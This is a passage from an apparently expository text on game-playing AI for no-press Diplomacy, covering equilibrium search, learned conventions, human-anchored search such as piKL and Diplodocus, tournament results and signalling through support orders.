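Faster algorithms still approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. Soleymani and Piliouras, for example, give a rule that keeps each player's total regret below a fixed limit however long they play, provided everyone uses it. The error then shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of iterations rather than to its square root.

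Aligned interests don't help much either. In *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) studied games in which a single function gives the change in any player's payoff when that player alone switches actions. The matching game is one of these, because a function that scores a matched pair of orders as 1, two attacks as 0 and two supports as −2 gives the right differences for both players. They proved that in some such games, even ones where both players always receive the same payoff, plain regret matching approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium quickly but takes exponentially long to get near a Nash equilibrium. An action's regret can become so negative that the algorithm doesn't try it again for a very long time, as happened on a small scale to Austria's support order. A variant that resets negative regrets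 to zero avoids this problem, but two separate runs can still reach different equilibria.

### Playing only one's own part

SearchBot controls only one player, so even a perfect coarse correlated equilibrium would be of limited use to it. It can play each of its own actions with the right frequency, but it can't make them coincide with the right actions by other players.

*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) shows how much players can lose this way in a game much like Munich, except that each player loses 1 if their choices don't match. With a shared coin, both players average 0.5. If they keep the same frequencies but choose independently, both average −0.25, and either would do better by always choosing their preferred action. So if players follow their parts of an equilibrium independently, the result may not be an equilibrium.

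In a two-player game with a fixed total, both players can't suffer this loss, since whatever one loses the other gains, but two allies can both suffer it when there is a third player. If Germany loses 4 whenever Munich falls, Austria and Italy average 2 each with a shared coin, and Germany averages −4. Without the coin, the allies average 1 each and Germany averages −2, so Germany gains what the allies lose by failing to match.

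MacQueen and Wright identify a class of multiplayer games in which nothing is lost by treating players' choices as independent. These games break up into separate two-player contests, one for each pair of players, and the two payoffs in each contest add up to a fixed total. A player's average payoff from an action therefore depends only on how often each opponent takes each action, not on whether opponents act together. They also prove that the loss is small in games close to this class. Their experiments with a small version of poker suggest that self-play ends up in a region of the game that is close to this class, which may be why similar methods do well in multiplayer poker.

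Support orders put Diplomacy well outside this class. Germany's loss in Munich depends on whether Austria's order fits Italy's, so you can't write the loss as one number for Austria's order plus another for Italy's. Any such sum is wrong by at least 2 in some outcome, half of what Germany stands to lose.

### Predicting players one at a time

The same problem affects programs that only want to predict what others will do. Anthony and colleagues trained their programs with a method they call sampled best response. It works out a good reply to the other players instead of an equilibrium for everyone. The program draws a few joint actions $b_1, \dots, b_B$ for its opponents and a set of candidate actions for itself. It then gives each candidate $c$ the score

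$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} V\big(T(s, (c, b_k))\big)$$

where $T$ gives the position that follows from $s$ and $V$ is the program's own estimated score there. It plays the candidate with the highest score. In training they used only two opposing joint actions and 16 candidates. The networks then learned to imitate the chosen actions, and the process started again.

To keep the programs from cycling through the same strategies, Anthony and colleagues used a form of fictitious play, in which each player responds to the others' average play so far. They point out that with several opponents, a standard policy network can't represent this average properly, because it predicts each player separately.

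Suppose Germany is preparing for the attack on Munich. In half of the earlier versions of the program, Austria attacks and Italy supports, and in the other half they swap roles. A network trained on all the versions correctly learns that each country attacks half the time. Treating these predictions as independent gives a 50% chance that one country attacks and the other supports. This happens in every version, so Germany will underestimate the danger.

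Their variant FPPI-2 fixes this by saving the earlier networks. It picks one at random and draws all the opponents' actions from it, so Germany faces a coordinated attack every time. One copy of FPPI-2 scored 22.4% against six copies of FPPI-1, the variant without this fix, while one copy of FPPI-1 scored 4.5% against six of FPPI-2. But FPPI-2 can also use its newest networks throughout the search, which Anthony and colleagues consider the more important improvement, so we can't tell how much the correlated actions contributed. The correlation also helps only in training, because nothing makes separate programs pick the same saved network when they play each other.

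SearchBot can coordinate the orders of a single power because its network generates them one unit at a time, with each order depending on the ones before it. For example, it can match an Austrian support order to an Austrian move, but it has no such link between that move and an Italian support order.

### How well it worked

SearchBot (2020) played 116 games against people over three months, and Gray and colleagues improved the program during that time. It won 16, drew 43 and lost 57, with an average score of 26.6% (standard error 3.2 points).

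They also invited the top two finishers from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, to look for weaknesses. In 35 games, each with one expert against six copies of SearchBot, the experts averaged 5.7% and scored only when playing France. They had averaged 22.5% against six copies of the blueprint, so most of the difference came from search.

A learning program had more success, though only against an imitation of SearchBot. SearchBot is too slow to train against, so Gray and colleagues trained a fast network to copy its play, then trained another program to exploit the copy. The exploiter scored at least 42% against the copy, compared with at least 54% against the blueprint. The copy is weaker than SearchBot, which they expect to be much harder to exploit, but they didn't measure this directly.

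Later programs have overtaken SearchBot. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin and colleagues) describes one that started from human play and improved through self-play. It scored 36.3% against six copies of SearchBot, while a single SearchBot scored 0.5% against six copies of it. Better networks account for some of the progress. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) drew the players for each game at random from eight programs. SearchBot averaged 13.4%, while a program with a similar search and newer networks averaged 31.3%. More recent work, such as *DipLLM* (2025), uses language models.

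SearchBot scored highly despite sometimes failing to work with other players. Gray and colleagues report that it did particularly well early and in the middle of games, but struggled when the other powers had to join forces to stop one that was about to win. In that situation it sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed a game in which SearchBot played France. Around 1906 it needed to stop attacking Germany and help Italy. It never did, and another player won. Goff gave SearchBot two out of ten for "terrible game awareness and strategy".

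Gray and colleagues confirmed one cause: in some positions, the short lists contained no action that could prevent the loss. A power with three units has 15 candidates out of roughly 18,000 combinations of orders, while one with ten units has 50 out of about $10^{14}$. They also suggested two other possible causes. Late positions vary hugely and have less human data, and the network's input includes only the board and the most recent orders, so it can't properly predict how players will respond to being attacked.

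### Why did separate runs agree?

If the matching game were typical of Diplomacy, copies of SearchBot would constantly get in each other's way. But in the positions Gray and colleagues tested, separate runs found compatible equilibria. This is a better result than the theory promises, since regret matching doesn't have to come near a Nash equilibrium with seven players. (One limitation is that they tested policies averaged over all iterations, whereas SearchBot plays from the final one.)

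The human-trained network that both runs share can only partly explain why they agree. It supplies the lists of actions, the play after the current turn and the value estimates. It doesn't otherwise influence the choice among the listed actions, because each starts with zero regret and therefore equal probability. Jacob and colleagues make a similar point, and found that this kind of search predicts human moves much less accurately than the imitation policy. The shared network therefore gives both runs nearly the same game to solve, but that doesn't ensure agreement. In the Munich example, Austria and Italy also had the same game to solve, and their runs disagreed half the time.

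However, the network can remove the tie before the search begins. If people playing Austria hardly ever support an Italian attack on Munich, that order won't be on Austria's list, and every run will find the one equilibrium that is left. The network's estimates can also favor one equilibrium. If human-like play tends to turn out much better for both allies after an Austrian capture than after an Italian one, regret matching will usually settle on the Austrian capture.

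A result from Bakhtin and colleagues fits this explanation. They retrained SearchBot's networks with a different architecture and entered one copy of the new version against six of the original. It scored 13.9%, almost exactly an equal share (14.3%). This suggests that a program can fit in with SearchBot without having the same network, as long as it learned from human games, but the new version might instead have been a stronger player that fitted in less well. By contrast, programs that Bakhtin and colleagues trained without human data did badly in games with one another.

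The shared human training is therefore probably much of the explanation. A more direct test would be to train two blueprints on separate groups of players with different habits and check whether searches based on them still agree. Gray and colleagues didn't try this. If this explanation is right, SearchBot relies on solutions to the coordination problem that people have already found rather than finding its own. It can use them only where people have a clear habit and the other players share it.

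### What a coordinating variant would break

SearchBot's method rests on four assumptions. Three of them already cause trouble in no-press, and private conversation breaks the fourth as well.

The search assumes that players choose independently on the current turn. If Austria and Italy have agreed on a plan, their orders depend on each other, and separate policies can't express that. For example, if each attacks half the time, their separate policies look the same whether they have firmly agreed to alternate or are guessing. To distinguish these cases, a program needs probabilities for joint actions, and its lists of candidate orders must include both players' parts of the plan.

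SearchBot also looks for an equilibrium of the current turn only. Austria and Italy could settle their dispute over Munich if Italy let Austria have it now in return for help taking Vienna next year. SearchBot can't work out such a deal because it assumes everyone follows the blueprint after the current turn. It counts Italy's later reward only to the extent that people tend to return favours in similar positions. Gray and colleagues suggest searching deeper, but the number of possibilities grows exponentially. Searching two turns, each with as many candidates as the opening, would involve about $5 \times 10^{16}$ combinations of joint actions.

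The third assumption is that all seven players will follow the blueprint after this turn, whatever they have promised and however their partners have treated them. The network's input goes back only to the previous movement turn, so a player who broke a truce two years ago looks the same as one who kept it, and agreements are worth much less as a result.

SearchBot assumes everyone has the same information. In no-press Diplomacy, all the players see the board and every past order, so one program can set up the current turn from all seven points of view. Once players can talk in private, Germany doesn't know what Austria and Italy have arranged, and Italy doesn't know whether Austria has promised Germany the opposite. SearchBot would have to predict each player's orders from conversations it mostly hasn't seen, and its own messages would change what the others expect it to do.

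## Conventions: why strong agents fail to match each other's play

Copies of SearchBot coordinate well with each other, probably because they all learned from the same human games. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program called DORA entirely through self-play, with no human games. Six copies of DORA decisively beat every outside agent they played, but a single DORA among six SearchBots did worse than average. Two DORAs trained separately also failed to coordinate with each other, even though they had learned by the same method. Bakhtin and colleagues think the programs had learned different conventions.

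### What a convention is

A convention is one of several workable ways of matching actions, and each player follows it because they expect the others to. Suppose that in one group of players, Austria always attacks Munich and Italy always supports the attack, so they coordinate without communicating. The opposite convention would work just as well, but a player who is used to it and joins this group will fail to take Munich, however well they played in their original group.

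The matching game shows roughly how stable such a custom is. The attacker gets 3, the supporter gets 1, and both get nothing if their orders don't match. If a fraction $x$ of Austrian players attack, an Italian player expects $x$ from supporting and $3(1-x)$ from attacking, so supporting is better as long as $x$ is above 3/4. Italian players therefore do better keeping to a custom they like less until a quarter of Austrian players break it.

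Unlike a rule, a convention is something a player can break without making an illegal move. The only penalty is that other players' orders no longer fit that player's. Particular players reach an agreement by exchanging proposals, while a convention can work between strangers who have never exchanged anything. A signal is an act that gives another player information, such as supporting a unit that nobody threatens. Players often need a convention to understand a signal, but many conventions, like the one about Munich, don't involve signals.

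Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop. Cars that trained only with each other might find an efficient way to take turns, but a car on a real road has to take turns the way the local drivers do.

### How DORA learned

DORA treats each turn as a small game of its own, as SearchBot does, but it learns its value function from the results of its own searches. For every position it reaches in self-play, it finds an approximate equilibrium of the current turn. It then moves its estimate of the position toward the average value of the positions that the equilibrium leads to:

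$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V(s) + \alpha\Big(r(s) + \gamma \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\,V(f(s,a))\Big)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the list of all players' estimated scores in position $s$, $f(s,a)$ is the position that follows joint action $a$, and $\sigma(a)$ is the probability of $a$ in the equilibrium. The reward $r(s)$ comes from the final result, $\gamma$ can discount later results, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose France's current estimate is 0.25, and the equilibrium leads with equal probability to positions worth 0.10 and 0.20 to France. Without discounting, the target is 0.15, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the new estimate is 0.24.

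The probability $\sigma(a)$ is the product of the players' separate probabilities. DORA therefore assumes, as SearchBot does, that players choose independently, and it builds this assumption into the values it learns.

In practice, one neural network stores the estimates and a second, the proposal network, proposes actions. DORA samples 250 actions for each player from the proposal network, keeps up to 50 of the most likely, and runs regret matching on those. It usually plays its part of the resulting equilibrium, but 10% of the time it plays a random candidate to explore more of the game. The proposal network then learns to predict the equilibrium policy.

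A program that learns this way can miss a good action forever, because the second network never proposes it and so never learns that it is good. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which France has an army in Tyrolia, deep in Austrian territory. The position looks excellent for France, but Austria has exactly two actions that dislodge the army and leave it no useful retreat. Random sampling would almost never find either one among Austria's more than four million legal actions, though human opponents found them quickly.

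DORA looks for such actions by changing good ones slightly. It takes one of a player's more probable actions, picks a random place on the map, and gives new random orders to that player's units near that place. During training it makes up to 1,000 of these variations and checks which does best against the other players' current equilibrium policies. If the best one is enough of an improvement, DORA adds it to the list and computes the equilibrium again. (The name stands for Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration. A double oracle is a method that repeatedly adds the best reply to a small game and solves the game again.)

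### Success with two players

Bakhtin and colleagues first tried DORA on France vs. Austria, a two-player variant with the same map and goal of 18 centres. It still has an enormous number of possible actions, but neither player needs an ally. Making local changes to good actions raised DORA's strength there by about 100 Elo points, compared with about 30 for adding random actions.

Five strong human players, including the one ranked first on webdiplomacy.net, played 26 games against DORA. They could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 87%, or 78% after correcting for luck in its own random choices.

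One would expect this from theory. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that an exact version of their learning rule, which uses a table instead of neural networks and considers every legal action, reaches an equilibrium in two-player games where the players' payoffs have a fixed total. In those games, it doesn't matter which equilibrium the players reach. In a seven-player game it does matter, and the proof no longer applies.

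### One against six

For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues again trained DORA from scratch, as well as the program that started from human play and went on to beat SearchBot. The table shows the average score of one copy of each program against six copies of another. An equal share would be 14.3%.

| Lone player | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-started programs |
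|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started program | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

Differences in strength alone can't explain these results. If DORA were simply stronger than SearchBot, a single DORA should score more than 14.3% against six SearchBots, and if it were weaker, a single SearchBot shouldn't collapse against six DORAs. Jacob and colleagues explain that one-against-six scores show whether an outsider can invade a group whose members all play alike. DORA and SearchBot can't invade each other's groups, and neither can DORA and the human-started program.

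Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a second DORA with a different random seed. One copy of the first scored 7.5% against six copies of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2% against six of the first. The two differed only in their seed, so their habits must have diverged by chance during training.

Starting from human play doesn't prevent this drift. The human-started program did best after 50,000 training updates, when it scored 36.3% against six SearchBots. By 300,000 updates its score had fallen to 28.4%. That program always drew its training candidates from a fixed model of human play. Another version, which also updated its candidates, scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000. More self-play made these programs worse partners and opponents for human-like players.

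### Conventions or unfamiliar positions?

The low scores might have little to do with conventions. A program that learns from self-play trains only on the kinds of positions that self-play produces. When one DORA joins six SearchBots, the game soon reaches positions that were rare in DORA's training, and its value estimates may be badly wrong. These positions are more familiar to the SearchBots, which can take advantage of DORA's mistakes even if no agent is trying to match another's orders.

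There is good evidence that such weaknesses exist. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program specifically to exploit DORA in the two-player variant, and it won 90.5% of the time, or 85.8% when DORA also searched for new actions during play. The two-player game has no allies, so failed coordination cannot explain those losses. In the seven-player game, another program trained from scratch without the search for new actions scored only 3.5% against six SearchBots. Brief further training with that search raised its score to 8.0%, so missing good moves had clearly lowered its score a lot.

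But unfamiliarity doesn't seem to be enough to explain the results. The human experts in the two-player variant also played in a style that DORA had never trained against, and they still lost. The seven-player game adds the need for partners, and that is where DORA's results fell apart. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the seven-player DORA used smaller networks and a somewhat different training schedule.)

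DORA is also bad at predicting people. When Jacob and colleagues tested it on human games, its most probable order matched the human's only 29.1% of the time. DORA uses the same network to guess what other players might do, so when it orders support for a human partner's unit, it will often name a move that the partner doesn't make. Diplomacy experts who later reviewed DORA's games noticed similar misjudgments. One wrote that DORA, playing as Turkey, repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. Another thought it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. The same expert also saw easily avoidable blunders when DORA was working alone.

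Both explanations are probably right, and they overlap, since players with different customs also steer the game into different positions. The two-way scores are strong evidence that separately trained groups end up with incompatible ways of playing, but they don't show how much of the loss comes from orders that fail to match. One could test this by giving the lone DORA an accurate model of the SearchBots' orders while leaving its value function unchanged. If its score rose sharply, matching was the main problem. Bakhtin and colleagues call their results strong evidence of multiple equilibria, but they didn't report a test like this.

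### Pulling search toward human play

A program can learn human conventions by imitating people, but imitation alone produces a weak player. Search makes it stronger but less human-like. Jacob and colleagues combined the two in an algorithm called piKL, which searches for high-scoring actions but charges each player for departing from a model of human play, the anchor policy. If $\tau_i$ is player $i$'s anchor policy, player $i$ tries to maximise

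$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a) \log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$$

The first term is the expected score. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and becomes large when a player often chooses actions that people rarely choose. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull toward human play. At zero, only the score matters, and at very high values the program simply imitates people.

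The search works much like SearchBot's, with repeated rounds in which every player adjusts to the others. At iteration $t$, player $i$ chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left\{\frac{Q_i^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right\}$$

where $Q_i^{t-1}(a)$ is the average score that $a$ would have earned in the earlier rounds. The term $\kappa$ makes the early rounds more random and shrinks toward zero. Once it is negligible, the rule becomes

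$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda}$$

So the program starts from the human probability of each action and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the action's value. Suppose people choose one action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and their values according to the search are 0.20 and 0.25. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds of the first action are $9 \times e^{-0.5}$, or about 5.5 to 1, so the program plays it with probability 0.85. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the odds are $9 \times e^{-5}$, and the probability drops to 0.06. The two actions are equally likely when $\lambda$ is about 0.023. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the further a given difference in value moves the program from human play.

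The anchor can also settle a dispute like the one over Munich. Suppose that in the human games Austria attacks 90% of the time and Italy supports 90% of the time. Two players who copied these habits independently would match 82% of the time. With a pull of strength 1 on the matching game's payoff scale, there is only one equilibrium, so separate searches have to agree. In it, Austria attacks 99% of the time, Italy supports 96% of the time, and their orders match about 95% of the time. If the strength is only 0.1, the payoffs outweigh the habit, and the opposite plan becomes an equilibrium again. A weak pull therefore makes the human convention more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

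Jacob and colleagues tested piKL on 226 human games that it hadn't trained on, and in matches against six copies of the imitation policy. With the strength of its pull toward the imitation policy set to 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. At 0.001, it was at least as strong as ordinary search and predicted human orders noticeably better. In a mixed pool of programs, piKL averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for a similar program without the pull. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the advantage in strength is small and uncertain. The improvement in prediction is clearer. They also got good results with human-anchored search in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

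### A spread of strengths

piKL uses a single strength both to predict other players and to choose its own orders. But people vary in how closely they follow common habits, and a program built to win should usually follow them less closely than the people it is predicting. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) therefore replaced the single strength with a range of strengths. They called the new version DiL-piKL, for "distributional lambda", and used it to build Diplodocus.

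In each round of the search, Diplodocus draws a strength for every player at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. It then chooses its actual orders using the lowest strength, 0.0001. In the earlier example with values of 0.20 and 0.25, players with the four strengths would choose the more common action with probabilities of about 0, 0, 0.06 and 0.85. Diplodocus would therefore predict that a typical player chooses it about 23% of the time, but would almost never choose it itself. Diplodocus assumes that other players' searches treat it as just another member of the mixed population, because real opponents don't know which sort of player it is.

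On the first turn the program uses stronger pulls and plays with a strength of 0.01, which gives it more varied and human-like openings.

Diplodocus also trains itself this way. It learns values much as DORA does, but uses DiL-piKL to find each turn's equilibrium and keeps the same anchor policy throughout. It therefore learns its values from games between strong agents that still play recognisably like humans but blunder less than pure imitators. Bakhtin and colleagues say this helps in positions where one side can hold out only with accurate play. They trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low with strengths of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with strengths of 0.01 and 0.1.

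A simpler approach is to assume that everyone else plays exactly like the imitation policy and learn the best reply. Bakhtin and colleagues built BRBot to do almost exactly this. They argue that it goes wrong because real people avoid very bad moves more reliably than the imitation policy does, and because the best reply is too finely tuned to that policy's quirks.

In a pool of programs, Diplodocus-Low averaged 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%, compared with 18% for BRBot and 13% for DORA, with standard errors of about one point. But the pool favored Diplodocus, because five of the eight opposing programs used the same kind of human-anchored search.

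### The tournament

The 200-game tournament was a better test, because the opponents were people. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew that a program was playing but not which power it controlled. They were anonymous and earned an hourly rate regardless of results, to discourage them from colluding. Each turn lasted five minutes, and games ended at a random point from 1909 onward. (For about the first 80 games, the contractor who ran them ended them too early too often.)

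Each program played 50 games:

| Program | Average score | Standard error | Elo rank among 43 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

The ranking includes only players with at least five games. A human who averaged 25% over 13 games came second. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are large. The results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people. On their own, they also don't clearly separate it from BRBot, because the four-point gap between BRBot and Diplodocus-High is smaller than its standard error of nearly six points.

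The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is much more convincing, at almost three standard errors. BRBot, which also had a model of human play, did much better than DORA too. So the tournament is decent evidence that knowing human habits matters a great deal, but weak evidence that Diplodocus uses that knowledge better than a plain best reply. The evidence for the second claim comes mostly from the pool of programs. DORA's 13% is close to an equal share, so its tactics apparently made up for much of what it lost through poor cooperation.

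Three experts then reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all three most wanted to cooperate with one of its two versions, but they disagreed sharply about which. Two thought Diplodocus-Low was excellent and cooperated well, while the third called it very weak and a poor partner.

### Using human habits without copying them

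Diplodocus played Germany differently from most people, according to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero and is quoted in *AI Finds A Way*. People usually rely on armies as Germany, but Diplodocus built fleets early and went after Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weak. France often had a chance to attack, but most people playing France didn't take it because they didn't see a naval Germany as a threat. Zijlstra found the opening extremely effective.

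The opening broke with one human habit but depended on another, which was that people playing France usually did not attack. If many people adopted the opening, those playing France might learn to attack, and it could stop working. A program anchored to old games would then be relying on a convention that players no longer followed.

In another game Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, so it couldn't build new units. It later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra told *AI Finds A Way* that when he is under attack, he now tries harder to reach safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia instead of defending his home centres first. He still won't play the full German opening. He suspects that experienced players would average better with it, but he hates the idea of losing a good game because he staked everything on one alliance. Experts'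 apparent conventions may therefore partly reflect a preference for steady results.

### Language models

More recent programs learn human habits partly from older ones. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a no-press player built on Llama 3 8B, a general language model with eight billion parameters. The researchers generated training data by having DipNet play games and running piKL on the positions, with DipNet's imitation of human play as the anchor. The language model then learned to give orders that piKL rated highly.

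The model reads a written description of the board and, like SearchBot's network, chooses orders one unit at a time. In games against six copies of DipNet, a version trained to write all its orders at once scored 0.8%. A version that chose orders one unit at a time but had no Diplomacy training scored 9.9%, and one that combined this method with Diplomacy training scored 29.4%.

In a pool of programs playing without search, DipLLM averaged a score of 23.0%, Cicero 20.8%, the human-started version of DORA 6.6%, and DORA 5.7%. The researchers estimate that DipLLM used 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. Programs like DORA normally rely on search, so leaving it out puts them at a disadvantage. But a single DipLLM also scored above an equal share against Ciceros that used search. Adding a little search to DipLLM raised its score against Cicero from 16.7% to 20.2%.

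DipLLM also beat general-purpose language models, averaging 60.7% in a pool where OpenAI's o3-mini got 16.3% and DeepSeek-R1 got 14.6%. Those models date from early 2025 and are far behind current ones, so the gap may be a poor guide to how a frontier model would do today.

DipLLM needed only 500 games of training data to pull well ahead of a DipNet trained further on the same games. This suggests that once one program has learned human conventions, passing them on to another takes little data. But DipLLM's results come from games between programs, several of which learned from the same sort of human games, so a good score is at best indirect evidence that it would work well with human partners.

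Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks*, try to do without such teachers. Their agent, also based on a model with eight billion parameters, plays Diplomacy and five other games and builds a written library of skills from its own experience. One skill from its games as Austria is to scout its borders and work out what its neighbours intend, dropping the plan if somebody attacks its home centres. A second agent adds, merges and deletes entries as more games come in. Wu and colleagues report that the system is competitive with frontier language models in multiplayer games. That comparison doesn't show whether its habits would suit experienced Diplomacy players, but written habits are easier to inspect than those encoded in DORA's networks.

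### Partners with no shared data

Human-anchored search can match the habits of the people whose games supplied the anchor, or of others who play like them. It can't work out the conventions of a group that has left no record of its games. Six DORAs play well together, but a model of human play is a poor guide to how they do it, and the human-started program scored only 3.2% against them.

Human game records can also contain conflicting conventions. If Austria attacks Munich in half of the games and Italy does in the other half, anchoring both players to the average leaves the matching game as symmetric as before. The program still needs to learn which convention its current partners follow, and a fixed anchor doesn't provide that information.

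One expert who reviewed Diplodocus-High saw a similar problem. When another player turned down the agent's preferred alliance, the agent often kept proposing the same one instead of looking for an alternative. It had learned what people generally accept but was slow to adapt to individual players.

Some researchers try to train cooperative agents without any human data. In their paper on Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues note that these methods have had some success in simplified settings, but that nobody had yet shown them to be competitive with people in large-scale collaborative games.

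## Signals carried by the moves themselves

In no-press Diplomacy, Austria can learn which conventions a particular Italian player follows only by watching that player's moves. The Italian player knows this and may choose a move partly for the impression it will make.

### What counts as a signal

A signal is a move that a player chooses partly because of what others will infer from it. Almost every move reveals something, but most moves aren't signals. If Italy builds an army in Venice to attack Trieste, Austria can see the attack coming, but Italy would rather have built the army in secret. A useful test is whether the player would have made the same move if nobody could see it.

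The clearest signal in Diplomacy is support that nobody asked for. Suppose an Austrian army in Trieste is in no danger, and an Italian army in Venice supports it to hold. The order changes nothing on the board, so Italy is most likely offering friendship. A support order can also suggest a plan. If Italy supports an Austrian attack from Bohemia to Munich that Austria didn't order, Austria may order it next turn. *DipLLM* also includes convoy offers among friendly gestures.

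A withdrawal can be more convincing. If an Italian army leaves Tyrolia for Piedmont, it can't attack Vienna or Trieste on the next turn. Austria can rely on that even if it doesn't trust Italy.

Players can also signal with orders that can't succeed. Paquette and colleagues give the example of a Russian army in St Petersburg that supports a move from Paris to London. Neither St Petersburg nor Paris borders London, so the order does nothing, but it may suggest to France that it should attack England. Players have also proposed a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter. Such orders are close to cheap talk, since the player gives up only whatever else the unit could have done that turn. Only some versions of the game software accept invalid orders. DipNet chooses only among valid orders, so it can't send these signals.

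### How often players support each other

Besides the human games, Paquette and colleagues counted supports between powers in 1,000 games in which versions of DipNet played all seven powers. Effective supports are again those that made the difference between success and failure:

| Players | Supports given to other powers | Share of these that were effective |
|---|---|---|
| People, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% |
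| People, public messages only | 11.8% | 12.1% |
| People, private conversation | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| DipNet, trained to imitate people | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| DipNet after further self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

Out of every 1,000 support orders in no-press games, people gave 147 to other powers, and about 11 of those were effective. DipNet gave 74, of which seven or eight were effective. So the two differed much more in ineffective supports than in effective ones, with about 136 ineffective supports for people and 66 for DipNet.

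Some of the extra 70 were probably signals, which people send and DipNet doesn't. But an ineffective support can also be a wrong guess about an ally's move, or a precaution against an attack that never came. The count can't separate these cases because it records only what an order did, not why the player gave it.

After training against copies of itself, DipNet supported other powers more often, but the share of effective supports fell by half. Its overall strength hardly changed. Paquette and colleagues conclude that coordination got worse, and they compare this with the failure of simple learning methods to find cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If the extra supports had become useful signals among the copies, we would expect more of their joint attacks to work.

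A version of DipNet trained on only the board, without the previous turn's orders, supported other powers about as often as the full version (7.3%), but only 7.5% of those supports were effective, compared with 10.2% for the full version. Past orders therefore seem to help a program work out who is allied with whom and what they will do next, though the players who gave those orders may not have meant to convey this information.

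### Was Diplodocus signalling?

In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, the expert player quoted earlier, describes the best-known example of a program seeming to signal. He was playing Austria in a no-press game, with Diplodocus as Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players normally take as an act of war. But it then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units to hold when there was no tactical need. Zijlstra took this to mean "I want to work with you". He started cooperating and left himself slightly exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

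The supports worked as a signal to Zijlstra, who changed his play because of them, but it is much less clear whether Diplodocus chose them for that effect. Because its search is anchored to human play, it chooses between two equally valuable actions in the same proportions as people do. So if people playing Italy often give Austria unnecessary support after a clash, Diplodocus will too, even if its calculations don't represent Austria's reaction. The fleets may also have had an ordinary use, since Italy needs them against Turkey and France.

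The betrayal didn't require a long-term plan either. Diplodocus works out its orders from scratch every turn. Supporting Austria may have looked at least as good as any other option while Austria was well defended, and attacking may have looked better once it wasn't. Another player would see the same moves if Diplodocus had planned the deception from the start.

The supports could also be read as signals. Diplodocus learned its values from games among human-like players, who may have treated Italy better after such supports. If the value function learned this pattern, the program gave the orders because of how others tend to respond, which is close to the definition of a signal. One could test this by replaying the position with a value function that doesn't take past orders as input, or with an Austria that ignores them. If Diplodocus still gave the supports, it wasn't giving them for their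 effect on Austria.

*AI Finds A Way* lists the episode among strategies that programs discovered. One player's memory of a single game is weak evidence of discovery, especially since imitation could have produced the same orders.

### Why a one-turn search undervalues signals

A program that looks only one turn ahead has trouble valuing signals. The sampled best response that Anthony and colleagues use, for example, scores an action only by the positions that follow from it, so two actions that always lead to the same position must get the same score. Unneeded support and an ordinary hold leave the units in the same places. If the position consists only of the board, the search can't score the support higher, however Austria would interpret it.

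Suppose Italy expects to score 0.20 if Austria cooperates over the next few years and 0.12 if it doesn't. If an Italian army simply holds, Austria will cooperate with probability 0.3, so Italy's expected score is 0.144. If the army instead supports an Austrian unit that doesn't need it, the probability rises to 0.5 and Italy's expected score to 0.160. The signal is worth 0.016, but a value function that takes only the board position as input gives both orders the same value. A search using that function will choose any other order for the army that it values even 0.001 higher.

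With the previous turn's orders as input, the network can learn that a power tends to do better after supporting a neighbour, and the other powers in SearchBot's simulated turns can react to the latest orders. But the support soon drops out of the network's input, so it can't distinguish a third friendly gesture in a row from a first.

A network trained to predict scores from human games may also overvalue signals. Players who support each other in these games are often allies already, and they do well partly because of the alliance. The network can't easily distinguish a support that creates an alliance from one that merely reflects it, so it may score Italy as if it had an alliance that doesn't exist.

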